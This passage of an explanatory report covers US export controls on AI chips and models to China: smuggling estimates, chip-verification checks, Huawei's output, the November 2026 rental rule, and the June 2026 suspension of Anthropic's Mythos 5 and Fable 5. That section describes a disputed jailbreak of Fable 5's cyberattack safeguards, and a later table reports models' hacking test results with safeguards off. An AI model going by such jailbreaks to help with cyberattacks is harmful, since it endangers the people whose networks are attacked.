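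The United States lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In December, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is about as fast as the H100. On the same day, according to The Wire China, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring accused of smuggling at least $160 million in Nvidia chips, many of them H200s.

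U.S. officials approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China under the new policy between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing records that a House committee released in November (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). Officials had marked the entries "Approved, not shipped". Almost 580,000 of the chips were Nvidia's, and the government was to get a share of the revenue (Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026)). The committee drew attention to four of the Chinese buyers, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing (Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026)).

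In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments of H200s and similar chips to China had been "trivial", although about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy them (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026)). Sales later rose, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The company then stopped shipping them and did not explain why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

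A week before Nvidia published that figure, Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy. That now looks low, because the $2.4 billion would have bought 60,000 to 96,000 H200s if it was all spent on them at $25,000 to $40,000 each. Even 96,000 is about a ninth of what officials had approved by May, so American refusals cannot explain all of China's shortage in 2026.

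The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that opposed the sales, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The approvals known so far cover less than a third of that number.

### Estimating what smugglers moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch combined two methods to estimate the total. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and it is 90 per cent confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

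One way to estimate smuggling starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then increased it for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that investigators and journalists had found a quarter of the diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10 per cent as at 80 per cent.

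The other method estimates sales by dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and some dealers advertise them. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Epoch's central estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents based on court and press cases, and 700,000 based on its count of dealers. This rough agreement is mildly reassuring. Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk also overlap with Epoch's, but the estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch modelled its dealer count on the CNAS method.

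The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (November 2026) wrote that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China, not counting chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which works out to one kilowatt each. Newer chips use more power, and if each needed two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, there would be 750,000. Epoch's central estimate was 466,000 chips, but it covered only the period through the end of 2025, so the two estimates could be compatible if smuggling continued at a high rate in 2026.

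SemiAnalysis sells access to the model behind its figure, and outsiders cannot easily check the model. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supported the figure with public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of that difference arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. The prices are more suspicious. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests AI servers rather than ordinary ones. *No Red Flags* puts this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

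Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, so these figures cannot give an exact number of AI chips. They are still useful evidence because they do not depend on anyone getting caught.

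### The cases behind the numbers

Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, and no court has established the facts in either. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They alleged that the defendants had sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China, though they seem to believe that at least half of the total did. Grunewald notes that the reported buyer, a firm in Bangkok, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to use the servers, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

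The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, but two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. The Justice Department is investigating, and Megaspeed denies smuggling anything. If Nvidia's second count is right, the total in Epoch's list falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

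Smaller cases keep appearing. On 1 October 2026 authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China under false statements about who would use them (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026, in *5G CATS*). C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates using public records, reported that Chinese universities were also acquiring restricted chips.

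Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would keep investigating (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). His concession establishes that smuggling happens, but not how much.

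### What officials can check after a sale

Nvidia often sells through server makers, distributors and small resellers. It is generally not liable for what a reseller does with a chip unless it knew about the diversion or ignored warning signs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that could be in place within about a year. The table shows six of them.

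| Check | What it can establish | Rated effectiveness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Whether the paperwork matches the licence | Low | People can forge papers |
| Site inspection | Which chips are in a building | High | Expensive, and needs access |
| Video inspection | The same, from a distance | Medium | Owners can stage or fake the video |
| Random return request | Whether the owner can still produce a given chip | High | Untried for export controls |
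| Response delay | How far a chip can be from a known server | High | Cannot see chips in transit or storage |
| Customer checks | Who owns the buyer | Medium | Cannot monitor the chips after the sale |

Even a site inspection can fail to detect diversion. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment runs. Inspectors also need to know how many chips should be on site, but BIS's records generally show how many a customer has received over time, not how many it currently holds.

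The response-delay check would not require a visit. A trusted server sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of waiting allows for at most 100 kilometres between the two:

200,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 100 km

A chip that responds in six milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the checker. A slow response proves much less, because ordinary network delays can make a nearby chip seem distant. The checker has to tolerate some delay to avoid accusing honest owners, but each extra millisecond it allows lets a smuggler move a chip another 100 kilometres away without being detected.

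Rajaraman and colleagues simulated a chip with its own 5G radio to try to reduce this variation in response times. On an ordinary 5G service, response times varied by about 39 milliseconds even without cheating, enough to hide a distance of about 3,900 kilometres. On a faster, more predictable service, they varied by 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. But the simulation used only one chip on an otherwise idle network. The radio would also have to be built into the chip's package, so the method could not locate chips that Nvidia has already sold.

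Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about the near term because recent chips can already sign messages. Nvidia has also introduced tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. A cooperative owner could use such software to show where its chips are. A smuggler would probably switch it off, but if licences required regular reports from chips, BIS could use a missing report to decide where to send an inspector.

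BIS has few inspectors. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. They would let exporters and accredited private auditors do much of the inspecting. That would probably catch careless smugglers sooner, but it would not bring back chips that are already in China.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Those 1.5 million have the speed of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's expected output for the same year is 5.9 million chips with the speed of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is:

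880,000 ÷ 23 million ≈ 3.8 per cent

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Part of Huawei's output also depends on foreign components. Engineers who took apart its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei apparently got the dies through an intermediary and built a large stock, which Epoch expects it to use up during 2026.

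Epoch built its estimate for 2026 mainly from the memory Huawei could get.

| Chip | Expected output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, from old stock or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

On these figures, about a third of the chips use foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

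SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Huawei's potential. It estimated that SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies in China, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. But SMIC has other customers, and a die is of little use for AI without fast memory. The two analyses differ mostly over which part of the chip limits production, and Epoch's also reflects how many chips Huawei can finish rather than how many dies SMIC could make. A rapid increase in Chinese memory production would therefore raise Huawei's output sooner than better lithography would.

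Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power and uses 170 megawatts. The estimate is based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the efficiency of the chips. In November 2026 that was about 7 per cent of the computing power at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 had nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, well over half of what Epoch's central estimate implies for the whole of China at the end of 2025.

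### How far behind is China?

Epoch's smuggling report gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That puts the world total at about 22 million. China had obtained another 1.2 million or so lawfully or from its own factories, which brings its total to about 1.9 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States, which gives the United States about 15.8 million.

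The same source finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. Putting these figures into the delay formula from the opening section gives China's lag behind the United States:

9 months × log2(15.8 million ÷ 1.9 million) ≈ 28 months

The controls probably caused only part of this delay. American companies spend far more on data centres, so China would probably have had less computing power than the United States even if it could have bought freely. Nobody knows how much China would have bought, so the last two columns of the table show the delay caused by the controls on the assumption that China would otherwise have had 20 or 30 per cent of the world total.

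| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | China's total | Lag behind the United States | Delay from controls, if China would have had 20% | Delay from controls, if China would have had 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 31 months | 14 months | 19 months |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 28 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 22 months | 6 months | 11 months |

On these assumptions, the controls had set China back by six to 19 months. The estimate varies by about eight months depending on the level of smuggling, and by about five depending on whether 20 or 30 per cent is used.

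The true delay could be shorter than estimated, because the totals leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and may miss some Chinese facilities. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds for that reason. The delay could also be longer, because H100-equivalents measure theoretical speed. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably do less useful work than the totals imply. Beijing also caused some of the delay by restricting H20 imports after Washington had allowed them again.

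The gap probably widened in 2026 unless smuggling increased a lot. Huawei's output and the licensed H200s together come to roughly a million H100-equivalents, about 4 per cent of what Nvidia alone expects to produce. At the end of 2025, China had about twice that share of the world's stock.

### What the shortage did to Chinese AI

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, a much smaller gap than the 22 to 31 months in computing power. The shortage may still have had an effect, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing, which helps a country with fewer chips catch up with any particular model sooner.

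Suppose the United States has 8.3 times as much computing power as China and both countries' totals grow 2.5-fold a year. Suppose also that better methods triple what developers can do with each chip every year, and that both countries learn the methods at the same time. Effective computing power then grows 7.5-fold a year, and China reaches today's American level after:

ln 8.3 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 1.05 years, or about 13 months

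China's delay would be 28 months without any improvement in methods, and about nine months with a sixfold yearly improvement. A one-time improvement that both sides share leaves the delay unchanged, as in the opening section, but continuing improvement reduces it by shortening the doubling time. The delay is longer if American companies keep their best methods secret, and shorter if Chinese developers rent chips abroad or learn from American models' answers.

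Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In a technical report in December 2025, DeepSeek attributed its model's narrower general knowledge partly to having used less computing power in training than the leading American developers. The next month, several Chinese AI leaders played down the idea that China was about to overtake the United States (eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026)). These statements are fairly credible because complaining about a shortage tells investors and customers that a company is at a disadvantage, although a shortage is also a convenient excuse for a weaker model.

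It is harder to know how much DeepSeek and its rivals achieved with the chips they could lawfully buy. Six people who spoke to The Information alleged that DeepSeek was training a model on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. In November 2026 researchers reported signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such signs would not show whether a developer had used smuggled chips or rented chips in another country, which was generally legal. Financing documents suggest that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

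Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese developers are also beginning to train models on domestic chips, as well as run them, and connects the shortage with a turn towards models that need less computing. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, a Chinese company can train a very large model without Nvidia chips. Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

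The shortage gave Chinese companies a strong reason to use computing power more efficiently, and some of the methods they developed might otherwise have appeared later. But Chinese developers publish much of this work, and Patel and colleagues point out that American companies use it too. A published method that makes every chip more productive helps a country with more chips at least as much as a country with fewer.

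Even with better methods, developers still need chips to serve customers and run experiments. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said meeting existing demand took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its computing power to research on the next generation.

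## Can controls reach rented computing power and AI models?

A Chinese developer that is short of chips at home can rent some abroad. For example, it can send its data and programs to a data centre in Malaysia, use the chips there for a few weeks and download the finished model. This was generally legal until November 2026, because American rules controlled where chips were sent, and these chips never entered China. AI models are similarly hard to control, because a foreign customer can use one without receiving a copy. During 2026 the United States tried to restrict both kinds of access. It lifted its controls on two AI models after 18 days, and its rule on rented chips is too new to judge.

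### Renting chips that one cannot buy

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this applies even if the chips are going to a third country. A Chinese company therefore could not put Nvidia's best chips in its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent time on chips that a Malaysian or Singaporean company had bought lawfully. When BIS (2026) reminded exporters of the licence requirement in May 2026, it added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop their existing work.

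BIS had long treated remote use as a service. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to bring remote access under the controls. He argued that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November.

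The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over smuggling. It served Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. Nvidia's first audit located about 86,000 of its chips. Epoch AI's figures for the ones Nvidia could not find imply that each was about 2.2 times as fast as an H100. If the 86,000 were equally fast, they came to:

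86,000 × 2.2 ≈ 190,000 H100-equivalents

That is about a tenth of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. Some of these chips may have served customers elsewhere, and Chinese companies could rent from other suppliers, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the scale.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began asking about remote users when it reviewed certain licence applications. The exporter had to list any remote users who were in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies were there, and the buyer had to screen its own customers. These terms did not cover chips that companies had exported without needing a licence.

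### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November BIS released a rule aimed at rented computing power, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just said the Commerce Department was late to restrict shipments to Megaspeed. ABC News reported that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

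The rule controls the export of chips rather than the rental of computing power. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This largely avoids the argument over whether remote access is an export, because shipping a chip abroad plainly is one.

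The rule also covers a data centre that signs its first large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster explains that this change of use can require a licence, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale. The de minimis rule does not apply, so chips built into a foreign server remain under American control.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the American measure of processing power, at one data centre or across linked ones. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit in H100s is:

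12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A data centre can therefore provide at most 758 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the limit. This number depends heavily on the chip.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,067 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B300 | About 55,900 | About 214 |

Suppose a developer rents 758 H100s for a year and gets 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the chips would perform:

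758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations

At that rate, training a model with 10^26 operations, the level at which the United States proposed in 2025 to control model weights, would take more than ten years. The limit allows research and smaller models but rules out the largest training runs.

A Chinese company might try to rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators. To train one model on all of them, it would have to move a great deal of data between the sites. It might also turn them into linked data centres, which the rule defines as facilities that share resources and work as a unified whole. Answering customers' questions is easier to split up, because each site can run its own copy of the model. The rule is therefore probably stronger against training than against everyday use. That fits its stated aim, which CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions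 on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes, of making it harder for these companies "to train advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.)

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

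Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government considers chips more likely than in most countries to be diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part of the rule if they file monthly reports. The table shows how the two parts work together.

| Data centre and customers | Licence needed for the chips? |
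|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the country |
| American company in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No, subject to monthly reports |
| American company in Malaysia, renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese company in Japan, renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary | No, if it has no other such customers |
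| Japanese company in Japan, renting 2,000 H100s to the same subsidiary | Yes, because the ultimate parent is Chinese |

### Objections and early effects

In early December, existing customers still had more than two months left, so there was no good evidence of how much the rule had reduced rentals. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to matter most to industry, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese companies from the rest. It also calls the government's claims about whether earlier rentals were lawful "contestable". If those claims stand, companies that relied on BIS's old position could face penalties for deals they thought were legal.

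How well the controls work will depend largely on what exporters know about their customers' customers. A chip may pass through a server maker and a reseller before it reaches a data centre. A Chinese tenant can rent computing power through a company that hides who owns it, and officials cannot tell from outside who is using a data centre. The rule requires sellers to investigate ownership, and the government has threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

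The licence requirement for the five countries also puts local operators at a disadvantage. A Malaysian company must wait for permission to buy chips that an American competitor in the same town can import freely. The Malaysian company therefore has a reason to consider Huawei's chips, although few are available.

Seven months before the rule, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that companies will eventually get around any single point of control. It recommended several layers of control, which could include restrictions on who may use a model. The United States considered controlling models in 2025 and abruptly did so in June 2026.

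### From chips to weights

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. In its last days, the Biden administration put some weights under export control through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The control covered only private weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the framework also sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to American technology, arms-embargoed countries got almost none, and the rest faced caps on imported computing power.

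Excluding published weights was consistent with the EAR's usual exemption for published information, although that exemption had not covered encryption software in 1996. The control on weights was never really tested, because the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control. Developers that sell access to their best models already have a strong commercial reason to protect the weights, and a licence requirement does not by itself prevent theft.

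### Eighteen days in June

The June 2026 case concerned Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models that Anthropic had just released. Fable 5 was a weaker version for the general public, with safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and other dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company without issuing a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

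*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control after the company refused.

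Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as much less serious, saying it consisted essentially of asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with such a weakness, developers could hardly release any. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

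Both sides had reasons to favor their own account, and the government did not publish evidence that would have settled the dispute. Tech Policy Press reported that at least one security researcher who had seen the work considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak. It also mentioned a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June after a review,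 according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 became available to foreign users again the next day, with tighter safeguards.

The order denied the models to foreigners, but only by denying Fable 5 to the American public as well. If the government was right about the jailbreak, the order gave Anthropic time to strengthen the safeguards. But it delayed foreign hackers very little if, as Anthropic claimed, they could get much the same help elsewhere. The order did give the government leverage. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases".

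### Is access to a model an export?

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the first letter. One is a power in the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence for items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreigner in every country, including those with no connection to any intelligence service.

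It was also unclear whether using a model counts as receiving it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send questions and get answers but never see the weights or source code. BIS had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The government could reply that users can train a rival model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, so the chance of reconstruction is a weak reason for treating access to a model as an export.

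A narrower theory is that some of an AI model's answers are controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes a model's instructions for cyberattack tools. That would justify controlling those answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

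Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to block chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but none was nearly as broad as this one. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, found the directive inconsistent with the administration's policy. An executive order earlier in June had set up a voluntary review of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing for them.

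On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models and their answers were informational materials, which American sanctions law protects. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably made a ruling less likely. Similarly, the government had loosened its encryption rules before the appeals court could rehear Daniel Bernstein's challenge to them.

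### What allies made of it

Customers in allied countries lost the models without warning, and some had already built them into their daily work. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report. According to Semafor, officials had also objected to some of the foreign partners who received Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company they considered too close to China.

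The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an argument that the order was not aimed at Europe. Americans lost the models too, and the government probably restricted foreigners because export control was its quickest legal tool. That account of the motive seems right, but a hospital or bank in Paris would have lost access whatever the reason, and it had no way to appeal.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that countries might turn to Chinese AI instead, and CEPA, another Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking elsewhere. No sales figures support either claim yet, and 18 days may be too short to change many buying decisions. But the worry has a precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States could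 deny others the use of GPS. Changing AI suppliers is far cheaper than launching satellites, so customers could respond to a second cutoff much faster.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Suppose a company charges $10 for every million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost:

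10 million × 1,000 ÷ 1 million × $10 = $100,000

The developer still needs chips to train its own model, and that model will be best at the kinds of questions the developer asked. But $100,000 is very little compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). Many developers do use distillation, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so a customer that does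 so breaks its contract.

It is hard to say how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese developers' own methods would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat anyway.

Export controls are poorly suited to stopping distillation. A ban on Chinese users would stop those who sign up under their own names, but a developer can use accounts in other countries, and the answers are ordinary text that anyone can forward. The model's owner has a better chance, because it can look for accounts that ask unusually many questions and close them. It also gets another chance with each new model, because a distilled model, unlike a copy of PGP, soon falls behind, and its developer has to go back for more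 answers.

### Models that anyone can download

Closing accounts doesn't stop people from using models whose weights are already public. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and planned to publish the full weights by the end of the month. British and American government institutes compared its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results.

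| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's own code through 41 recent browser flaws | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap was still large in July. A control on the best American models could therefore have kept some hacking ability from foreign users, but not the ability to break into a poorly defended network.

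An American export control cannot recall weights that a Chinese company has published. It would affect American developers much as the old encryption rules did, because if they stopped publishing weights, foreign users could download Chinese ones instead. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the United States cannot stop the spread of the most advanced AI through export controls. Beijing could slow that spread by telling Chinese companies to keep their best models private. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, countries that rely on Chinese models as insurance against Washington would then have replaced dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing. They could keep using the copies they already had, but those would become outdated.

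Published weights most resemble cryptography, because they cost almost nothing to copy and have foreign suppliers. The resemblance is weaker for closed models because the weights stay on the developer's computers and the developer can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an American company in the 1990s could not switch off an encryption program it had already sold. Controls on encryption and on AI models also affected users at home. Many Americans ended up with weak encryption in the 1990s, and the American public lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

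Hardware is the other main difference. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up four bits, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Just holding them would take:

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5

or at least 18 H100s, which would cost about $450,000 at $25,000 each. An intelligence agency or a medium-sized company can afford that, so chip controls will not keep a published model from a determined user. Serving millions of people takes many thousands of chips, and controls on chips and rentals can still limit that.
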